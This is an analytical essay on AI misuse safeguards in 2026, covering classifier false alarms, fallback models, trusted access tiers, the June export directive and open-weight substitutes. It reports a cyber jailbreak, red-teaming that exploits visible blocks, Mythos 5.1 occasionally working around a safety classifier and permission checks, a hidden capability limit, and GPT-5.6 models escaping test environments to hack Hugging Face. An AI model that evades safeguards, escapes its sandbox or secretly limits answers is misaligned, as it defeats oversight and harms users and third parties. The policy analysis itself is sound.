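Better detection hardly changes this. Even if the classifier caught 99.9% of malicious sessions, only about one flag in 100 would be correct. Cutting false alarms to 0.1% would help far more, making about one flag in 11 correct. Applying the classifier only where misuse is common would also help. If one in 100 of the people who ask for a working exploit were malicious, half of the same classifier's flags on those requests would be correct.

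A two-stage check reduces false alarms too. Suppose the flagged sessions in the example go to another classifier, which confirms 95% of the malicious ones and wrongly confirms 5% of the harmless ones. About 94 malicious sessions and 500 harmless ones would remain, so nearly one flag in six would be right, but the second check would miss five more malicious sessions. This assumes that the two classifiers make unrelated mistakes. In practice, a language model may flag the same harmless requests as a probe, which would make the gain smaller.

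Because a single flag is weak evidence about a person, the response should be mild. Closing the account after every flag would punish about 100 innocent customers for each guilty one. Passing the request to Opus 4.8 instead would give those customers a somewhat worse answer.

Anthropic reported that Fable 5's safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average, but nobody knows how many sessions are malicious. If one in 10,000 were malicious, as in the example, and the safeguards triggered in close to 5% of sessions, only about one in 500 triggered sessions would be malicious, even if the classifiers caught all the malicious ones.

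Many of the rest would not count as false positives under Anthropic's definition, which covers only blocks on things the classifier was not intended to block. When Fable 5 turns away a penetration tester with a signed contract, the classifier has worked as designed, but the tester still doesn't get help. Counts of false positives alone therefore understate how much the blocks hinder honest users.

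### What the blocks cost, and how Anthropic narrowed them

The 5% average also hides large differences between users. A novelist might never see a fallback, but a biology student in June would have seen one for most biology questions. In August, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced a change that cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in the company's tests. By Anthropic's later standard, most of the original biology fallbacks had therefore been unnecessary. The change mainly helped people who were asking everyday questions, such as what a laboratory result or a symptom might mean, or learning biology for a course.

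The cyber blocks became broader after the Amazon report and narrower later. Anthropic first trained a new classifier that stopped the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, which inconvenienced every Fable user who wrote software, even though the gap it closed had, by Anthropic's account, exposed nothing dangerous.

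Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI, quoted a stronger objection during the suspension. According to the passage, the reported requests had worked because they were defensive, and no developer could remove that ability without making the model worse at fixing bugs and checking repairs. Willison himself feared that officials were about to ban any model that could help people secure their code. The objection fits what is known about how coding skill carries over to attacks. To check a repair, a defender often has to test it against the original flaw, and that test can look a lot like an exploit.

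Fable 5.1 partly relieves the burden that blocking places on defenders. Anthropic used a language model to pick out purely defensive sessions from the cyber-related traffic of Opus 4.7 and 4.8, then checked how many each set of classifiers would block. Fable 5.1 blocked significantly fewer than Fable 5, though still more than Opus 5 or Sonnet 5. It also did better at allowing searches for flaws in source code, and Anthropic reports that it caught every category of harmful request in a separate test. This suggests that much of Fable 5's blocking of defensive work added little safety. But the sessions were classified as defensive by a language model applying Anthropic's policy, and the harmful requests in the separate test did not come from people adapting to the new boundary.

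The blocks did hinder defenders. Anthropic's own traffic includes blocked requests for secure coding and for patching known flaws, and its policy deliberately blocks penetration testers. It is harder to say how much this hurt security, because a blocked request may have meant ten more seconds of work with Opus 4.8 or a serious flaw left open for another month. Comparing how long organisations took to find and repair flaws with and without the blocks would be a better measure than counting blocked requests, but none of these tests recorded those times.

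The block on developing frontier AI caused a different problem, because at launch Anthropic made Fable 5 less effective at this work without telling the user. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Mowshowitz's commentary on the June system card, quotes the company's estimate that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations. Users complained, and within days Anthropic replaced the hidden limit with a visible fallback. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that "We made the wrong tradeoff" and warned that users might see more false alarms as the company refined the classifiers.

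Hidden limits have one advantage over visible blocks, which show an attacker which requests to change. Anthropic's automated red-teamer used visible blocks in this way. But if a model's answers may be secretly limited, users can't tell whether a poor answer is the best it can give, and the great majority of those affected would be honest. A security team that relied on such a model to check its code could wrongly conclude that the code was sound. Visible fallbacks look like the better choice for that reason alone.

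### When a weaker model takes over

In Anthropic's behaviour audit of the complete Fable 5.1 system, which ran about 720 investigations per model, falling back to another model made the scores slightly worse on several measures. A replacement that behaves less well than Fable 5.1 keeps doing so after it takes over the conversation. This suggests that the replacement sometimes helped with requests Fable 5.1 would have refused, although the audit reports overall scores, not individual cases.

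The difference in resistance to jailbreaks is much larger. Fable's flagged cyber requests go to Opus 4.8, which is easier to misuse than Fable. Anthropic's automated attacker succeeded on 57% of its tasks with Opus 4.8.

Anthropic argues in its defence that the replacement model is also less capable, so its help is less useful, and that scores this low mostly reflect a willingness to give slight assistance. This defence is reasonable as long as Opus 4.8 is freely available, because an attacker who was refused outright could use the same model directly. It also explains the earlier audit of Fable 5 with safeguards on, in which more than half of the conversations fell back to an Opus model but the system as a whole was still less open to misuse than Opus 4.8 used directly.

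The argument weakens if Anthropic withdraws Opus 4.8 from general use or tightens its safeguards. Fable would then give attackers something they could not otherwise get from Anthropic, and a plain refusal would be safer.

### Harm outside the blocked subjects

A block only covers the subjects that someone has listed. Fraud and scams are outside the scope of Fable's cyber classifiers unless they involve malware or another form of hacking. So are financial crime and cryptocurrency theft. Anthropic says that separate classifiers cover some of the excluded subjects and that it does not consider others harmful. The scam network in Poipet, which used ChatGPT for romance fraud and fake investments, would probably not have triggered a block on hacking.

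For many such requests, the main protection is the model's training, together with any standing instructions. Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 on harmful requests in 16 areas and seven languages, with the production classifiers off. The model gave no harmful help in 94.67% of cases by itself and 99.53% with the instructions from Anthropic's chat site, so it failed about once in 19 requests without them and once in 200 with them. A company that builds on the model through the programming interface gets the 94.67% rate unless it writes good instructions. Trained refusals rarely get in the way of honest users. Fable 5 refused 0.01% of harmless requests on sensitive subjects without the chat site's instructions and 0.49% with them.

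Blocks designed to stop people must now also withstand the model itself, which is skilled at programming. While monitoring its own staff's use of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found rare cases of the model working around a safety classifier to finish a task the user had set. This and related behaviour, such as getting past broken permission checks, occurred in fewer than 0.01% of the monitored responses, and the model did not appear to have any aim beyond the task.

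Finally, everything a classifier blocks is still in the model's weights, so anyone who stole them could run the model without the classifier. In June, Anthropic judged that a highly sophisticated state that made a determined attempt could have a significant chance of reaching Mythos 5's unprotected biological abilities this way. Anthropic did not think states were prioritizing this.

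## Limiting who may use a model and for what

Fable's classifiers assess requests but have almost no information about who sends them. In trusted access programmes, a company vets people or organisations and gives those it approves a model with fewer safeguards. How well these programmes limit misuse depends on whether the company can tell whom to trust, and on what it can still see of users' activity after approving them.

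### From GPT-2 to structured access

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a one-line opening for several plausible paragraphs. The company feared that people would use it to produce fake news and spam, so it first published only a small version. It then released larger versions in stages while looking for signs of misuse, and published the full model that November after finding no strong evidence of any. Staged release gave outsiders time to study the model, but it did not permanently limit who could use it or for what. Anyone could download each version once it was released, and OpenAI had no control over what they did with it.

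When OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, it kept the model on its own servers and let developers send it text over the internet. Developers had to describe each application and get OpenAI's approval before offering it to the public, so the company vetted both developers and their intended uses. OpenAI had to review every product, and a product's description reveals little about what its users will type. OpenAI ended the waiting list for developers in November 2021. In March 2023 it dropped the review too, saying that better automated monitoring had made this possible.

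In *Structured access* (2022), Toby Shevlane made the general case for keeping a model on the developer's servers. People can then use the model only through the developer, who can control how they use it and stop them from modifying or copying it. The developer can also give some people more access than others, and withdraw access later. Today's programmes all depend on this arrangement, so none of them would work for an open-weight model.

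### Project Glasswing and its successor

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, and offered it only through Project Glasswing. Babu (2026) reports in *Anthropic to let partners share Mythos cybersecurity findings with others* that members, including Amazon, Microsoft, Nvidia and Apple, could use the model only for defensive security. In May Anthropic began letting members share what they learned about threats with others who might be exposed to them. The change was sensible, since thousands of organisations may run the same flawed software. By early June the project had about 200 members in more than 15 countries, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Releases Claude ‘Fable 5’ Publicly, Keeps Mythos 5 for Select Partners*.

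Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program is open to applications, unlike Glasswing, which was for a select group. Until October, the program had one level of access and covered only the less capable Opus and Sonnet models. It now includes Mythos and has three tiers, described in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*.

| Tier | Work it allows | Who can apply | Most users allowed | Target for a decision |
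|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised break-ins, building exploits and other attack tools | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems, such as power grids and bank transfers | Organisations | 25 | None |

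An organisation applies once, through an administrator. It gives its legal name, address and registration number, and describes its security work. People applying for themselves need a government-issued photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Every organisation must also attest that it protects its own accounts. For Defense Access, this means using multi-factor authentication and replacing API keys (the passwords software uses to reach the model) at least every seven days. Red Team Access also requires background checks, company-controlled devices and limits on outgoing network connections.

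Applicants for Red Team Access must then show that they do this kind of work. A testing firm can point to a recognised accreditation or a recent credit for discovering a flaw. A smaller firm with neither must have been in business for at least a year, employ two certified testers, and supply a recent contract, report or client reference. Anthropic warns that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough.

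These checks are much better at establishing who users are than what they will use the model for. A company's own red team must confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance, but Anthropic has no obvious way to verify each approval. The model can't verify it either, and Mythos 5.1 already accepted claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Opus 5. Once Anthropic has approved an organisation, limits on what it uses the model for depend mainly on its promises, the remaining safeguards and monitoring.

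An approved organisation has no access until its administrator assigns it, on most products to particular roles or workspaces. Some activities are forbidden at every tier, including extortion, election interference and the mass destruction of data. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at any time. It generally requires members to let it retain their data so that it can look for misuse, but organisations that already had an exemption from data retention for Fable or Mythos can keep it for internal work. Anthropic therefore probably has less data to examine if somebody in one of those organisations misuses the model.

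Approval covers only work on the organisation's own systems. An organisation must apply again to sell a service built on this access, and Anthropic favours services whose customers don't use the model directly. A security firm's staff may run Mythos for a client and hand over a report they have reviewed. Since the autumn, firms with Defense Access have also been able to apply to offer defensive products whose customers cannot direct the model or see its raw output. Anthropic does not yet accept applications for products that customers can prompt. It applies the same reasoning to Claude Security.

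Biologists have a separate Life Sciences Verification Program. Approval for security work leaves the biology safeguards unchanged at every tier, so a penetration tester who asks Mythos about biological viruses should meet the same blocks as before. Keeping the fields separate limits the damage from a mistaken approval, because someone who deceives the reviewers in one field does not gain access in the other.

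### OpenAI's Daybreak tiers

*Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes the two tiers of OpenAI's Daybreak programme. Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders a general-purpose model, GPT-5.6 Sol, without the external filters that screen ordinary customers' security requests. Daybreak Red adds models trained for security work, which also refuse fewer requests. To measure the difference, OpenAI compiled advanced requests, such as chaining several exploits or bypassing a login check, and counted how many each model would carry out.

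| Model and access | Advanced requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary safeguards | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Removing the outside filters made almost no difference on these requests, because Sol had been trained to refuse them anyway. A criminal who got into Daybreak Blue would therefore gain far less than one who got into Red. They would still gain something, because Blue is meant to help with tasks that attackers also do, such as finding vulnerabilities and analysing malware. They would also have one fewer barrier to jailbreak. OpenAI's test measured only how often the models responded to these requests, so it doesn't show how well Sol's refusals would withstand determined attempts to get around them.

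Individuals can apply only for Blue. OpenAI says they must be at least 18 and have a paid plan, an identity check and a physical security key, a small device they need to sign in. Their accounts no longer accept passwords. Red is for approved businesses. In both tiers, the relaxed safeguards apply only when a user turns them on for work that needs them.

Blue applies to fewer of the newest models. The standard safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra, which took over a whole simulated network in testing, still apply to Blue users and are relaxed only for Red users. Access to GPT-6 Cyber requires a further approval that most Red members do not automatically have. Johnson reports that OpenAI added stricter identity checks for this model and more frequent check-ins with the company when a user asks for something high-risk.

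Companies without the staff to run such models can use them through a partner. Accenture, IBM, CrowdStrike, Cisco and Palo Alto Networks can build Daybreak's models into their security products and services, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* presents this as a way to benefit without running a specialised AI programme. It also leaves more of the vetting to the partners, who may know their customers better than OpenAI does but also earn money by accepting them.

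### Gemini 4 Argon's thirteen days

In July 2026, Google reserved its security model Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber for governments and trusted partners and did not publish its selection criteria, according to TechRepublic's *Google Holds Back Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber as CodeMender Enters Preview* (2026). It later launched the Fairwind Program, which Google's *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* describes as being for a trusted group of Google Cloud customers, government agencies and security partners.

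Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* gives some of the rules for access to its specialised security model. Google examines an applicant's security history and record of ethical conduct. Members may give the model only to their internal security teams, must track which employees use it, and may not share or resell access. They may analyse malware or simulate attacks only for defence or academic research.

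On September 30 Google withheld a general-purpose model in the same way. Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that Google was keeping Gemini 4 Argon, its most powerful model, from the public for the time being. Kovacs's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* (2026) reports that a select group of defenders in Fairwind got the model first, without the usual guardrails. Subscribers to Google's most expensive plan would follow once the company was satisfied that the model was robust enough, according to Schenck's *Google pulls back the curtain to tease Gemini 4 Argon* (2026).

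Thirteen days later, on October 13, Google opened Argon to subscribers on two of its paid plans and to paying developers, according to Oberoi (2026) in *Gemini 4 Argon is finally here*. Google says the model refuses to write malicious code or give instructions involving dangerous biological materials, though Oberoi points out that these results come from the company's own tests. The model's safeguards then replaced a list of approved users as the main protection against public misuse.

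A 13-day head start is useful for finding flaws but very short for fixing them. Google said that Argon had found a critical vulnerability in software that hospitals worldwide use. To fix a flaw like that, the software's maker has to write and test a patch, and then every hospital has to install it. The early access probably did more to show Google how the model behaved and give defenders some practice with it than to make software safer before the public release.

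### The restrictions of June 2026

In June the US government, rather than a company, decided who could use the strongest models. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on June 9. Axios notes that this was less than three months after the company judged that no safeguards were good enough for a general release of a model this capable. Earlier that month President Trump signed an executive order that set up a framework for the government to examine the most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. Participation was voluntary, and officials were still working out how the framework would operate.

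On June 12 the government issued an export control directive that barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5. It cited national security, and Anthropic believed the directive was prompted by the jailbreak that Amazon's researchers had reported. *Cyber Experts Urge US to Lift Ban on Anthropic's Frontier AI Models* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Anthropic suspended both models for all customers to be sure of complying. Ordinary accounts do not record nationality, which may be why Anthropic did not keep serving Americans.

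Two days later, 54 security chiefs, practitioners and vendors signed an open letter asking the government to lift the directive. They accepted that the models were good at finding flaws and building exploits. But they argued that other models could do the same, so it was dangerous to take these away from defenders while adversaries were advancing. They also asked for an open and scientific process for judging such risks in future. Some signatories worked for security companies with a commercial interest in getting the models back. However, Anthropic's later comparison with other models supported their factual claim about the flaws in Amazon's report.

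On June 26, OpenAI announced that GPT-5.6 Sol would at first be available only to about 20 customers approved by the Trump administration. OpenAI restricted the release at the government's request and said that this kind of process should not become the long-term default, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026). Hours later, Anthropic announced that the government would let it restore access to Mythos 5 for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers.

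Fable 5 stayed offline, even though it was the same model with more safeguards. Keeping it offline makes sense only if officials trusted a short list of users more than they trusted the classifiers. They may have been right about the immediate risk, since 20 or so known companies are much easier to watch than the general public. But the government had published no criteria for choosing the companies. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress who co-wrote a bill to regulate AI, complained that appointees were deciding company by company, without any law, process or oversight.

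*Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the government lifted the controls on June 30 and that Fable 5 returned on July 1 with the stricter classifier Anthropic had trained to block Amazon's technique. By August, OpenAI was also offering GPT-5.6 Sol to ordinary customers with its standard safeguards.

The directive restricted people by nationality, which is a poor guide to intent. It would have excluded a Canadian hospital's security team but not an American criminal. A trusted access programme at least takes into account what the applicant does.

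### Flaws found and flaws fixed

Glasswing's members were supposed to use their early access to repair software before attackers had models as good as Mythos. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of flaws that its AI has found. In a critical review of the ledger, the security firm VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers (Infosecurity Magazine, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, November 2026). By that count, only about 4% of the flaws had a recorded fix.

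This figure may be too pessimistic. A maintainer can fix a flaw without anybody updating the ledger, and members may have fixed flaws in their own products that were never listed there. The count also gives a trivial bug the same weight as one that would let an attacker take over a bank's systems. If maintainers fixed the worst flaws first, the 217 fixed flaws could account for much more than 4% of the danger.

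Still, record-keeping probably doesn't explain such a large gap. More likely, a model can find flaws much faster than people can check reports, write fixes and make sure nothing else breaks. Mozilla did well with successive Claude models because it had engineers who knew Firefox and were paid to fix it. Many open-source projects depend on a few volunteers, who have no more time to fix flaws when 200 large organisations are given access to Mythos.

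An unfixed flaw known only to its maintainer is no more dangerous than it was before anyone found it, but the maintainer loses the advantage of having found it first as soon as attackers can use a model of similar ability. Limiting access therefore gives people time to fix flaws, and its value depends on how many they fix before attackers can use such a model.

OpenAI has more impressive results. It used GPT-5.6-Cyber to find two flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine that could be combined into a serious attack, and reported them to Google, which issued a fix. OpenAI officials said that GPT-6 Cyber had found at least 81 new flaws in Firefox, and Johnson reports that developers have patched them. These discoveries improved security and show how useful the models can be, but OpenAI made them itself, so they don't show how much approved customers have achieved with the models.

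The evidence from customers is mostly testimonials. The technology chief of SpecterOps, a security company with early access to GPT-5.6-Cyber, said that the model had finished work in under a day that earlier models had not managed in weeks of occasional effort. He also said that fewer unnecessary refusals helped researchers keep up their momentum. OpenAI chose both the customer and the quotation, so his account indicates what the programme can do for a skilled team but may not be typical.

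### Who is left out

Capable researchers who work alone probably lose the most. They can get Defense Access from Anthropic or Daybreak Blue from OpenAI, which cover confirming a flaw or analysing malware. Neither company lets them apply for the higher tiers, however good their record is. An independent researcher who needs a working exploit to convince a sceptical software company that a flaw is serious may therefore have to do without the best models, while a large consultancy can use them for routine tests.

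This rule makes sense because an organisation has a registration number and a reputation, can usually be sued, and can supervise its staff, whereas an individual can disappear. But criminals can register companies too, and requiring small firms to be at least a year old would be more likely to delay a patient attacker than to stop one.

Small organisations, by contrast, may not have anyone to meet the conditions. Anthropic's programme isn't available on its free plan, and from December 15 even Defense Access will require users to adopt phishing-resistant authentication and replace long-lived API keys. A bank can easily arrange this, but a small charity or a town's water company may find it difficult, although it may need the help more. Managed services and OpenAI's partners can do the work for them for a fee. Single-purpose products such as Claude Security also help, since they require no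 vetting.

Many defenders were meeting high refusal rates across the leading models in August, according to Axios. Anthropic warns that even approved members may have permitted work blocked while it refines its safeguards. Its reviews for Red Team Access are also taking longer than the two-week target because of high demand. For a company dealing with an attack, even a two-week wait has the same effect as a refusal.

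Where an applicant is based also matters. According to the October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, the company considers the legal environment in which an organisation operates and the risk that somebody could force it to hand over access. It is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve the military, intelligence agencies or police. Anthropic reviews every applicant for Specialized Access together with the US government, so foreign operators of power grids depend partly on that government's assessment of them. Anthropic says it is working to make more foreign organisations eligible.

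These precautions are reasonable, given that a Russian espionage group and researchers with links to state programmes have used Claude. They also leave some hospitals and utilities with weaker tools because of where they are. Attackers operate across borders, and they can exploit a flaw in widely used software just as easily in a country whose defenders could not get the model.

Too much monitoring may drive away the careful users whom a restricted-access programme most needs to admit. In late October OpenAI told Daybreak Blue users that it would use data from sessions on personal accounts to improve its models, even if the account holder had opted out. Johnson reports that this angered people who feared that OpenAI would train competing products on their work. OpenAI then clarified that members could still opt out of training, and that it would use the data only for safety. Security researchers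 often work with unpublished flaws, so a record of their sessions would be valuable to a rival or a thief.

### How vetting can fail

An attacker can bypass the checks by logging in as someone who passed them, which is why so many of the conditions concern passwords, devices and keys rather than the applicant's character. OpenAI's physical keys make a stolen password useless, and Anthropic's weekly replacement of API keys limits how long a stolen one works. None of this stops an approved employee who decides to misuse the model or takes a bribe to do so.

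That risk grows with the number of users. If 1,000 organisations each filled all 75 of their Red Team seats, 75,000 people could ask for working exploits. If only one in 10,000 of them meant harm, there would be seven or eight attackers, each with access to help that the public blocks are meant to prevent. The caps on users keep this number down, and monitoring might catch some attackers, but no vetting process could be expected to exclude them all.

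Vetting users also does not prevent a model from acting harmfully on its own. According to Johnson, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models were involved in a series of unauthorised hacks during the summer. In one case, models escaped from the company's internal test environments and broke into part of Hugging Face, a large online repository of AI models and code. OpenAI says GPT-5.6-Cyber was not involved. No person intended the break-in, so it was not misuse. Vetting customers would not have prevented it, because OpenAI was running the models itself.

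The Hugging Face incident is relevant to trusted access because such access removes safeguards that might otherwise interrupt a model when it goes too far. OpenAI acknowledges that models with fewer safeguards carry extra risk from both misuse and the model's own behaviour. It advises customers to run these models in isolated environments and to define which systems they may access. It also trained GPT-6 Cyber in a simulation of the incident to teach it to stay within the limits its user sets.

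No published study measures how much misuse any of these programmes has prevented. Researchers would need to know who the programmes excluded and what those people used instead, and both are hard to observe. People who never apply leave no record, and a company that rejects an application may never learn whether the applicant was a criminal or an honest researcher with poor paperwork.

The closest thing to direct evidence is that Fable and Mythos are almost completely absent from the misuse cases in Anthropic's September threat report. For Mythos, this could mean that vetting worked, that so few people had access that misuse was unlikely anyway, or that the few who misused it were good at hiding. Companies could reduce the uncertainty by publishing how many applicants they reject and how many approvals they later withdraw for misuse.

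## Whether restricted users turn to other models

A restriction on one model reduces harm only if the people it stops cannot do as well with another. A criminal whom Anthropic turns down for Red Team Access can still try a weaker public model, a rival company's model or one that anybody can download. A simple formula takes this into account:

harm prevented = N × b × (p₁ − p₂)

N is the number of people who would misuse the model, and b is the share of them that the restriction blocks. Their chance of success is p₁ with the restricted model and p₂ with the best substitute.

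In a hypothetical example, 1,000 people want to misuse a model, and a restriction blocks 900 of them, who all turn to a substitute. They would succeed 20% of the time with the model and 12% of the time with the substitute. The restriction therefore reduces successes among those 900 people from 180 to 108, preventing 72. An estimate that ignored the substitute would credit the restriction with preventing all 180.

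| Success rate with the best substitute | Successes prevented |
|---|---|
| 0% | 180 |
| 6% | 126 |
| 12% | 72 |
| 18% | 18 |
| 20% | 0 |

Blocking 99% of would-be misusers instead of 90% would prevent only about seven more successes. If misusers' success rate with the substitute model rose from 12% to 18%, the restriction would prevent 54 fewer successes. A company can therefore tighten its safeguards and still prevent less harm than before if someone else releases a better model.

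### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes that everybody who is blocked switches to the best substitute, but some people will give up. If half of the 900 blocked people gave up, the restriction would prevent 126 successes instead of 72. The formula also assumes that blocked people are typical, but those who get past a restriction are probably the most skilled, so the people it stops may have been less likely to succeed even without it.

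Detection matters too. A restriction that drives attackers off a monitored service and onto private computers may make them harder to catch.

The formula also gives every successful attack equal weight. If the stronger model mainly makes each attack more harmful, counting successes understates the restriction's benefit. Finally, the result applies only to one point in time. The substitute will improve, and defenders can use the time until then to prepare.

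### How far behind the downloadable models are

Open-weight models are the most important substitutes because nobody can withdraw them or ban their users, and people can remove their safeguards. Researchers usually measure them by their lag, which is how long ago the best closed models performed as well as the best open-weight model does now.

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of the research group's findings, includes how far open-weight models lag on an overall capability index and a cyber index. Two government institutes tested GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) ran a broad set of tests for its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). The British institute, AISI, used 70 short hacking tasks and several simulated networks for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. The post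 *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes a Lyptus Research study of the length of hacking tasks that models can complete.

| Source | What it compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Overall capability | 4 months on average |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Overall capability of GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
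| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | 8–10 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 on short hacking tasks | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 on simulated networks | Almost 7 months |
| The Decoder, on Lyptus Research | Length of hacking tasks | 5.7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 on the cyber index | 6–7 months |

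Open-weight models lag the leaders by longer on private benchmarks, whose questions developers cannot see. CAISI's two main software tests show a similar pattern. On the public test, GLM-5.2 scored 75% and Claude Mythos Preview scored 90%. On the private test, which asks models to rewrite programs in another language, they scored 42% and 80%. The tasks differ, so secrecy may not explain all of the wider gap, but public scores probably make open-weight models look closer to the leaders than they are.

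It is unclear whether the cyber lag is shrinking. AISI's figure of 4 to 7 months is lower than the 6 to 10 months it measured through most of 2025, but AISI warned that open-weight models might not repeat the large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. Epoch AI's October figure is also at the upper end of AISI's range.

Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is probably the strongest downloadable model for general work. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis gave it 55 points in October. Claude Opus 5.5 had 58, while Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon each had 53. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) confirms that anyone could download the model by November 5. A person shut out of Fable 5.1 that week could therefore get a model about as good for general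 work, paying only to run it. Anthropic pulled ahead again later in November by releasing stronger models.

Western companies have released weights too. The Next Web reported in October that Mistral had released the weights of Large 4, a trillion-parameter model. Amazon released Ergo's on December 1. Since the formula uses only the best substitute, for an attacker who can run Kimi, these releases matter only if they outperform it at the task in question.

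There is much less evidence on biology. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often and in more detail than the US models it tested, but it did not check whether the answers were right. On FrontierScience, a set of hard problems in biology, chemistry and physics, GLM-5.2 scored 74.5% and Mythos Preview 83%. These scores suggest a fairly small gap in scientific knowledge, but they are weak evidence about laboratory work, where the trial in Cambridge found no clear benefit from even the leading models of mid-2025. If neither model helps a beginner much, p₁ and p₂ are both low, and restricting the better one prevents little harm by beginners. The calculation may be very different for a trained virologist.

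### From months to chances of success

The formula uses the difference in the two models' success rates, which can't be calculated from a lag in months. Restriction prevents nothing if a job is too hard for both models, or if it is easy enough for both that an attacker loses nothing by switching. It matters for jobs between these extremes, and those jobs change with every release.

In July 2026, the leading US models could build many exploits that Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, could not. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested K3 on the 41 browser flaws in ExploitBench. K3 did not build a full exploit for any of them, while the leading US models built full exploits for 20 on average. On The Last Ones, a simulated company network, K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, and the leading US models completed 28.5.

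But K3 completed the whole network attack in one of its ten attempts, three months after Mythos Preview became the first model to do so, so the lag looks shorter if a single success is enough. An attacker with hundreds of possible victims may not mind failing nine times out of ten, although on a real network each failure could alert the defenders.

Attackers can also make up for a weaker model by running it for longer. Lyptus Research found that raising the token budget of GPT-5.3 Codex, a closed model, from two million to ten million increased the length of hacking tasks it could handle from 3.1 to 10.5 hours of a human expert's time. At the rate of progress in the same study, an improvement that large would otherwise take about ten months. If open-weight models gain as much from larger budgets, this could offset their whole lag behind closed models. They are cheap enough to make this practical.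 AISI paid $12.50 per task for Claude Opus 4.5 and an estimated $0.28 for the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro on tasks that both models solved every time.

By autumn the gap had narrowed for some kinds of attack. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, the test of reproducing known flaws, slightly above the 83.8% reported for Mythos 5. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 was still behind Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could build working exploits, for roughly $1,000 each, from Firefox fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped. Restricting access to Mythos therefore does very little to prevent people from building exploits this way.

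Moonshot's decision about K3.1 Pro fits the formula well. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that the company removed material about cyberattacks from the model's training so that the release would not extend what freely available models could do. On Moonshot's test of exploiting real flaws, the released model solved 81% of tasks, and a version trained without the cuts solved 90.5%. DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, another open-weight model that an attacker could use instead, scored 85.7%. The cuts therefore seem to have lowered K3.1 Pro's score by 9.5 percentage points, but they lowered the best score available from a downloadable model by only 4.8. K3, the model that K3.1 Pro replaced, had scored 33.3%, so the new model was far better at building exploits even with the cuts.

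### Who would switch

The best direct evidence of people switching comes from deepfake pornography. Cuevas and Ribeiro (2026) found that total activity did not fall after the website Mr. Deepfakes closed in 2025, because users moved to other sites. *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* (Rescorla, 2026) cites this result. For those users, p₂ was about as high as p₁, and few seem to have given up. But moving to another website takes minutes, and these users had already looked for such a site once. Switching is harder for someone who must set up a large language model.

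People who want to use their own hardware have to wait longer for a good substitute, because models such as Kimi K3.1 Pro and Mistral Large 4 are far too big for an ordinary home computer. Moonshot AI's download page for Kimi K3.1 Pro, *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, lists 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up about 2.8 terabytes at one byte each. Mistral Large 4 is about a third of that size. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the best closed models within a year.

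An attacker can avoid the hardware problem by renting computers or paying a company that hosts the model. A hosting company can monitor and ban its customers, though, so the attacker loses some of the freedom that makes open-weight models attractive. This access may still be enough for some attackers. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from building exploits when the two institutes tested it. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests but none of the exploit-building tasks that CAISI gave it.

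CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* predicts that terrorist groups will rely overwhelmingly on commercial models, open-source tools and widely available platforms. If that is right, restrictions on commercial products will affect these groups, but they will also be able to find substitutes. Skilled attackers have already switched to substitutes. Axios reports that they used open-source agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government.

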